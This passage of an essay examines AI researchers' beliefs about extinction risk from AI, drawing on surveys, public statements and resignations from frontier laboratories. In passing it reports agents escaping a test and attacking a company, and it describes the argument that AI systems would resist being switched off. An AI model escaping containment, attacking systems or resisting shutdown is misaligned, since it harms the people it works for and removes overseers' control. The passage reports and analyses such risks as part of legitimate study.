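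Critics soon called the statement marketing. The Los Angeles Times quotes its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Customers who believe a product might become powerful enough to end the world will probably expect it to be good at office work. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz thought AI companies might be asking for regulation in order to influence the rules, as social media companies had done. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes a retired nuclear scientist, Cheryl Rofer, who dismissed the statement as a bid for attention by "software people" when the world already had global warming and nuclear weapons to deal with.

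The charge doesn't fit some signatories well. Hinton had just left Google and Bengio worked at a university, so neither needed to sell a chatbot. LeCun accused Altman and Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would help their companies, but he treated Hinton and Bengio as sincere, though he thought the lobbyists could use their warnings.

Some executives had also expressed the same fear long before they had anything to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, and in 2015 Altman wrote privately to Musk about the danger. So they didn't invent the fear to promote ChatGPT, though it may still have been useful to them, since Altman was trying to interest Musk in a new laboratory when he wrote.

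People can profit from saying what they sincerely believe, so evidence of sincerity doesn't fully answer Merchant. The executives' choice of what to sign is more informative. According to the Los Angeles Times, executives of the major AI companies had not supported the March letter, which would have stopped their largest training runs for six months. In May they signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them. They may have thought a pause unworkable, as Hinton did, but their signatures on the May statement show only that they were willing to be associated with the fear.

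The same argument returned in September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a value that might reach $2 trillion. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people called his post a publicity blunder or calculated fear marketing, but points out that leading figures in the field had said similar things for years. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His estimate might persuade an investor that the company's technology is powerful, but saying that the company has no plan to control it would be an odd way to market it.

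## What thousands of researchers said when asked, 2016 to 2026

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers less famous than Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and the results of the two largest surveys seem to conflict. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In the other, half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

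### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey run from University College London in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written any of 43,325 papers added to an online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Some built AI systems, while others applied AI in another science or studied its effects on society.

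About 87% of these researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier. The two groups agreed more closely about particular harms. When choosing from a list, both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting these answers by hand after an automatic method proved unhelpful. Each answer could go into up to three of about fifty categories. The table shows some of these categories.

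| Chief worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam points out that few of these answers described a particular case. Someone who fears that terrorists will design a virus and someone who fears that students will cheat can both write "misuse", so some of these respondents may have had a catastrophe in mind.

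Comparing the 25% with the 3.4% is also a little unfair, because the larger figure combines four categories and the smaller is only one. Adding alignment, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety to existential risk gives at most 12%. Even that overstates the concern, since one respondent counted under advanced AI said only that AGI was "the most interesting one". Harmful use by people still came up about twice as often.

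Two thirds of respondents thought that the people who build AI should be responsible for what it does in use. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected researchers to leave that responsibility to users, as Serber and others had left it to politicians. But the questionnaire's phrase, "the people who create AI systems", can mean a company or somebody else's laboratory, so a university theorist can agree without accepting any personal responsibility. Respondents' worries about how AI is used also fit the older attitude of leaving responsibility to others. According to the summary of the full results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), researchers want the public to take part once there is something to use, not when researchers are choosing what to build.

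Academic and industry researchers differed less than one might expect. About the same share of each group named existential risk. 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text and images, although the rule would be expensive for industry. Industry researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much, and almost none of them named the environment as their chief concern.

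### Why belief in AGI goes with both haste and worry

Of the London respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not believe in AGI) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). The 5% and 1% presumably apply to each of existential risk and alignment, since the two worries together made up about 7% of all answers.

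This difference is small in percentage points, but it is unlikely to be an accident. If the people who wrote an answer were divided about AGI like the whole sample, about 1,900 of them thought it inevitable and 890 did not. Then about 95 people in the first group and 9 in the second named the worry, a difference of roughly five standard errors. (Some of the smaller differences in the study could be due to chance, because the team compared many worries across several groups.)

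Believing that AGI will exist goes with both wanting to hurry towards it and fearing it, because people who think it will never exist have no reason to do either. People who expect it can look forward to its benefits, fear it, or do both. The published results don't show how many did both, but about nineteen out of twenty believers named a worry other than extinction, so those who want speed may mostly be different people from those who fear extinction.

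Inevitability alone is a poor reason to build AGI faster. A large earthquake in California may be inevitable, and people there use the time before it to strengthen buildings. To want AGI sooner, someone must also believe that it will be good or that a worse group will otherwise build it first, as OpenAI's founders did. Wanting to build AGI could also lead people to believe it is inevitable, because they may find it comforting to think it will arrive whatever they do, much as Bengio wanted to believe his work was good. A questionnaire that measures both opinions on the same day can't show which came first.

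The London team didn't define AGI or set a date, so someone who expects it in two hundred years could call it inevitable. This helps reconcile their result with a smaller survey they cite, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

Two smaller studies point to a similar division. In Vael Gates's earlier interviews, researchers who expected AGI tended to be more interested in alignment. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence,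 the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off.

Some experts may be unworried because they don't know the arguments about AI risk, as Field's result suggests. But the lack of worry could also come first, since people who think AI is only a tool have little reason to read about machines with goals of their own. And LeCun knows the arguments well and rejects them.

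### The chance of extinction, according to researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times, mostly asking them for forecasts. It invites people who have recently published at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the fourth survey's results.

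The table's second column gives the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Even chance of such machines | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 72% |

In the best-known question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from about 16% to about 18%.

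The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that in the 2024 survey a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. With answers this far apart, 10% isn't a consensus. Most respondents do agree that the chance is too large to ignore, though, so Hanania overstates the disagreement a little when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

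The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. The median is the middle answer when all the estimates are put in order, and people tend to choose round numbers such as 5 and 10. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in 2023, about 47% of answers were 10% or higher. In 2024 the figure was 51%. A shift of four or five people in every hundred was therefore enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

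People also tend to drop the number's qualifications when they repeat it. One example is Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a programme from the Washington State broadcaster TVW, he put the median view at something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But respondents were also counting futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and nobody knows how much of the 10% those futures account for.

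Support for safety research has grown steadily, and the largest rise came before ChatGPT. But respondents were rating how much "society" should prioritise it, which did not commit them to doing any themselves. The 2023 survey also covered Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Some 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. A researcher with that view can support safety research indefinitely while working on something else.

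Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose something faster. A year later, 34% preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. The share wanting much slower progress grew from 5% to 9%. So although many researchers accepted that there was a serious chance of catastrophe, they did not form a movement to slow AI down.

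### How much depends on the question

AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the same question, and the answers show how much such estimates depend on wording. In 2023, one version asked when machines would be able to do every task, and another asked when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, yet respondents gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098.

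Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the difference. One possible reason they give is that people in the second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. Thinking about what a surgeon does may have reminded them of obstacles.

Forecasts also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. People asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that can do every task said, on average, 17 years away. Those asked for the chance within a fixed number of years gave answers that implied 34 years.

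The extinction estimates changed with the wording too. All respondents in 2023 divided 100% among five outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of the worst. They gave that outcome 9% on average, whereas the mean answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment was about 16%. Having to leave room for the other four outcomes may have kept the 9% average down.

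A second direct version covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, so it should have received a lower probability than the general question. But 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could explain a gap of that size, but the expected drop still did not appear. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

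Surveys by other teams vary even more:

| Survey | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Extremely bad outcome of advanced AI | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome of advanced AI | 5% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues, people with a record of accurate forecasts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

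Karger's team also found that members of the public gave estimates almost a million times smaller when the question came with examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to influence, but nobody has much practice at estimating the probability of something that has never happened. The surveys therefore support the claim that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are a poor basis for choosing between 5% and 10%.

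Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019, before the field suddenly became famous, and published the results in 2021. A strong majority already wanted safety research to have higher priority and thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. But people can hold such opinions without doing much about them, as the hurried impact statements at NeurIPS in 2020 suggest.

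### How one person can give both answers

The London team's 3% and AI Impacts' 10% are answers to different questions. A researcher might be certain that criminals will use AI for fraud this year and also think there is a 10% chance that AI will end human control within the century. She would say 10% if asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, but she may well say fraud if asked what one thing worries her most. Portfolio reconciles the two surveys in much the same way.

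AI Impacts' own results support this explanation. In its 2024 survey, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes ranked first, with 83% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 77%. For two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. Both teams found that researchers worry more about how people will use AI than about what AI will do by itself. But AI Impacts also found that a large minority worry seriously about what AI will do by itself. The London survey could not have shown this because respondents could choose only one chief worry.

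Researchers can also expect AI to bring both great good and great harm. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their patterns of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, expected both to be high. Only 20.6% were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

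It is still strange that our imaginary researcher doesn't name extinction as her main worry. If 10% were her chance of extinction alone, the expected loss would be about 800 million of the people alive today, which is worse than any plausible amount of fraud. She would name extinction if she took the number literally and worried in proportion to expected harm. She may think the danger is too far off to worry about now, or that most of her 10% is the chance of people losing power rather than dying. She may also have given a number only because the form required one.

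The last explanation probably applies to many respondents. Only about 10% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their estimates may still be reasonable, but an estimate someone first considers while filling in a questionnaire can hardly have motivated their work. In the same survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

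### What the two teams think of each other's methods

O'Donovan and colleagues say the framing of the AI Impacts surveys undermines the value of the findings. They object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for people who think about AI's risks in other terms. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

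Some of the people AI Impacts invited had similar complaints. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to having to assume that machines will one day be better than people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

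Van Erven's point is a good one, because two people who both write 10% may be imagining unrelated events, one a war between states armed with AI and the other a machine that escapes control. Dietterich's objection applies to the question about five outcomes. The direct questions about extinction didn't contain the assumption Dietterich objects to, and the average answer to them was higher, so the assumption doesn't explain the alarming figures.

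Critics also point out that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think and that she had written at length about the arguments against extinction. Her team also published the framing effects that critics use against it, which counts in her favour.

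In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the London team cites as a response on the methods of both surveys, Grace writes that people underestimate how robust her survey is because of misunderstandings, which arose partly because she described its methods too briefly in 2022. Her team's methods also imply a criticism of the London survey. AI Impacts pays respondents and reveals little about the subject in its invitation, to avoid hearing only from people who care about AI's dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. Asking for a single worry also captures only what comes to mind first, and does not measure how seriously someone takes the second or third.

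The London team has its own commitments, as part of a project meant to give the public more say in AI. Its paper recommends that policymakers and researchers work on harms already of public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The 3% figure can't support that advice, because it shows only what worries researchers most, and a danger may need more attention because few people think about it.

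### Who answered and who didn't

Most of the people invited to each of these surveys did not respond. The London survey had a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who began the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of those invited. The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when 2,052 of 19,874 people replied and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Such rates are common in large surveys of scientists, but they bias the results if people with one opinion are more likely to reply.

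A short calculation shows how much harm. Let w be the true share of researchers who would give extinction or disempowerment at least 10%, and suppose that they are k times as likely to answer as everyone else. Their share among the answers is then

kw / (kw + 1 − w).

If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply to the 2024 survey, its figure of 51% would mean a true share of about 34%. If they were half as likely, the true share would be about 68%. A moderate difference in willingness to reply could therefore make a minority look like a majority, or the reverse.

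People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can have very different views from researchers in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at one such event at Harvard, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate of the risk was about 50%, three times that of the researchers. Some of the gap comes from slightly different wording and a later date, and many in the audience were not AI researchers.

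Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Few respondents had thought much about the subject, which also suggests that enthusiasts were not heavily overrepresented. Neither check can rule out that respondents held different opinions from non-respondents of the same age, country and seniority. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are hopeful about the field's potential, which could bias the results towards optimism.

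Newer polls are small. Cybernews, a news site, questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% thought that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, and 22% thought AGI already existed. Sampling error alone is about nine points either way in a poll this small, so the result doesn't show that support for slowing has risen since AI Impacts measured it at 34% in 2024. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university put it at 60 to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

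### The missing question about motives

None of these teams has published AI researchers' own accounts of why they do their work. AI Impacts asks what will happen and what society should do. The London team's summary of its full results covers researchers' visions, values, worries and views on responsibility, but not why they entered the field or stay in it. The survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came a little closer. Given a choice, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That answer describes their priorities rather than their motives, and it was also the more respectable of the two options.

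It would not be hard to ask AI researchers why they do their work. Alice Lam's questions about puzzles, reputation and money would suit them well, with one added about preventing harm. A team could ask the same people every few years and compare their answers with what they went on to work on. This would show whether researchers who say they are motivated by concern behave differently from those who say they are curious.

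Such a survey would still have trouble reaching the people whose motives matter most. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier laboratories are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences whose authors it invites.

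## Why researchers leave the laboratories and why they stay, 2018 to 2026

Surveys reach few people at frontier laboratories, but outsiders can see some of their choices. Some resign in protest, while many others stay despite sharing the same worries. Either choice can reveal a motive if the person gives something up to make it, although people also change jobs for better pay and stay in them because they like their colleagues.

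### The Google protest over Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Many employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. That spring about 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google's managers promised not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

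The protesters objected to one use of AI, and most did not claim that the technology itself was dangerous. Signing was easy, and an engineer who left Google in 2018 could quickly find another well-paid job. The protest therefore shows that many people disliked the contract, but not how much they would have given up to stop it. It still succeeded, and Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

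Later protests achieved less. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (2024) reports that 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic was the only AI laboratory to refuse. An engineer who objected to military work had fewer employers to move to than in 2018, so a threat to resign was less believable.

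### Why OpenAI's staff backed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit with a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and OpenAI's founders had given the board control so that it could overrule the business. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, and he was back by 22 November.

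Most of these people worked for a company whose stated purpose was safe AGI, and they sided with its chief executive against the board meant to protect that purpose. They had reasons compatible with caring about safety. The directors never explained in any detail what Altman had done. In their letter, the employees also complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". An employee who thought OpenAI was the most careful laboratory could sincerely believe that saving it was the safest option.

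They also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone at matching pay, so employees would have lost little money by carrying out their threat to leave and might have lost much more by doing nothing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, later said that employees were also afraid to oppose him. She was defending her own decision, but it would have been hard for employees to refuse to sign the letter once nearly all their colleagues had signed it.

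People could have signed the letter because they were loyal to Altman, wanted to sell their shares or believed in the mission, so a signature is weak evidence of any one person's motives. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed and said he regretted taking part in the board's actions.

### The departures of 2024 and the right to warn

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

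Leike and Sutskever both kept working on advanced AI after leaving OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Sutskever announced his own laboratory in June. These moves are consistent with concern about risk, but they also served other motives, since Leike needed computers for his research and Sutskever became a founder again.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, took a larger financial risk. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI's exit papers required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, according to The New York Times.

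The journalist Kelsey Piper described these terms in Vox that May. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his money, but he had made his decision when he expected to lose it, which is strong evidence that he cared about being free to criticise the company. The terms also make earlier departures harder to interpret, because a former employee who said nothing might have been content or bound by the promise.

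In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI or still did, and six of these signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
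- to support open criticism;
- not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers involve nothing illegal. Staff may also not know where to turn. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports a survey of insiders at frontier laboratories in which over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Some staff may therefore stay silent out of fear or ignorance.

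### Sharma, Turner and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he made no specific accusation against Anthropic and also said he hoped to study poetry. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week. It linked them to ethical concerns, a link that Sharma's letter supports only loosely, and acknowledged that the exact reasons varied.

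In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) describes trying for months to change Google's policy before giving up. He began in January, after federal officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services used by immigration authorities. He soon turned to the Pentagon's demand that AI companies allow "all lawful" uses of their models.

Turner, an alignment researcher, thought that losing 100 ordinary research engineers would hardly affect Google but that losing a few stars would seriously harm it. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that allowed such weapons or mass surveillance. Turner took holiday to write a 25-page alternative, which required human control over each use of force and banned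 using AI for bulk profiling of people not already under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts, and managers who overruled it would have had to tell Google's AI staff every year.

Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the panel. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sent Turner to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never gave him an assessment. The contract Google signed in April allowed "any lawful government purpose". According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), it barred autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but also denied Google any control or veto over lawful uses. Turner considers the restrictions non-binding. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) notes that Google told reporters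 it still opposes the barred uses.

Turner's documents and petition support his account of his motives better than a farewell letter alone would, because he spent months on the problem while he still hoped to stay. He admits that readers cannot verify what he says about private conversations. His campaign may have had some effect. He quotes a press report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of what happened in 2018, and that the Google employees who signed the brief added to officials' concerns. Turner had recruited some of those employees. But his plan needed someone more powerful to threaten to leave, and he doesn't believe that Dean made that threat.

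In a shorter version of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that people who made the 2018 pledge and remain at Google should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. Dean quit in August with three colleagues to start a company, saying they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge but says that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon, so it is unclear whether the resignation should count as a protest.

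Other employees responded differently to military contracts. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon but said she was proud of what she and her colleagues had built, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. At Google, René Mayrhofer, a director for Android security, called his resignation "unavoidable" in a letter that TechRadar quoted. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work, but he did not announce that he was leaving.

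Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over existential risk. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In his note, reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He considered this too great a gamble for a private company, and wanted agreements between laboratories and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

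Coxon was leaving capabilities research, so he stopped contributing to the work he objected to. When someone like Leike or Sharma resigns, the company loses safety work instead. Coxon didn't explain in his note why he had worked on pretraining for three years, or how worried he was when he began.

He told Wired that he spoke out partly because of incidents such as the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the company (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at a security company, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start. Someone alarmed by the same breach who agrees with Dinaburg could see it as a reason to stay and improve their company's defences.

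Some people who resign over safety worry mainly about dangers other than extinction. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left because he thought the AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and needed a different culture. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, says Robinson worries mostly about more ordinary dangers.

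### What the people who stayed said

Evan Hubinger's post about extinction was a reply agreeing with Coxon, and he kept his job at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, also supported Coxon publicly and stayed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said senior employees were more concerned than junior ones. Marks also said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right about senior employees, how worried people are cannot by itself explain who leaves.

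A public statement from July shows how many people combine the two. In it, employees of frontier companies asked for ways to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Signing doesn't prove that someone fears extinction, and it was easy for people whose managers had signed. Still, 267 signatories withheld their names, which suggests some thought signing might harm them at work.

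In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). He says he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and that he would leave if he didn't (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, in Czech).

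Jeffrey Ladish reached the opposite conclusion and left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of survival to a coin toss. He thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another, since any of them could stop on its own.

These interviews are good evidence of the reasons worried researchers give, but not of how common each reason is. Palisade found people through its own contacts, mostly reached those who had something to say, and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety researchers. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, runs Palisade. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

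### The case for staying

Nanda's reason is the strongest for safety researchers, because they need to study the most capable models and outsiders often see those models late or never. If a worried researcher resigns, the company may also replace her with someone who worries less, or close the position. If she stays, she can argue against a risky release while it is still under discussion, and she can warn people outside if something goes badly wrong.

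Each of these benefits depends on conditions that she can check. Her research has to reduce danger more than it helps the company build and sell stronger models, which was the point in dispute over training on human feedback. She has to achieve more than her likely replacement would, and more than she could at a university, a government institute or a nonprofit. Arguing from inside works only if managers listen. Turner got a reply from DeepMind's chief executive, but nothing came of the proposal.

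People who raise concerns inside a company also don't always get to choose whether to stay. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, the company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they had warned that new model designs could be harder to understand and control. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared, but the firings may make colleagues more cautious either way.

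Staying is also comfortable, so a researcher has reason to distrust her own argument for it. She can guard against self-deception by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the release of a model that failed a particular test. Nanda's condition is that his work still reduces the risk, but he judges this himself. His reason applies only to safety researchers. Someone who does pretraining needs a different argument, usually that a careful company must remain among the leaders.

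A few people may keep working on AI for reasons unrelated to reducing risk. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed people across Silicon Valley off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi about a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans do. Sun doesn't think the belief is common in the laboratories.

### Pay and unvested equity

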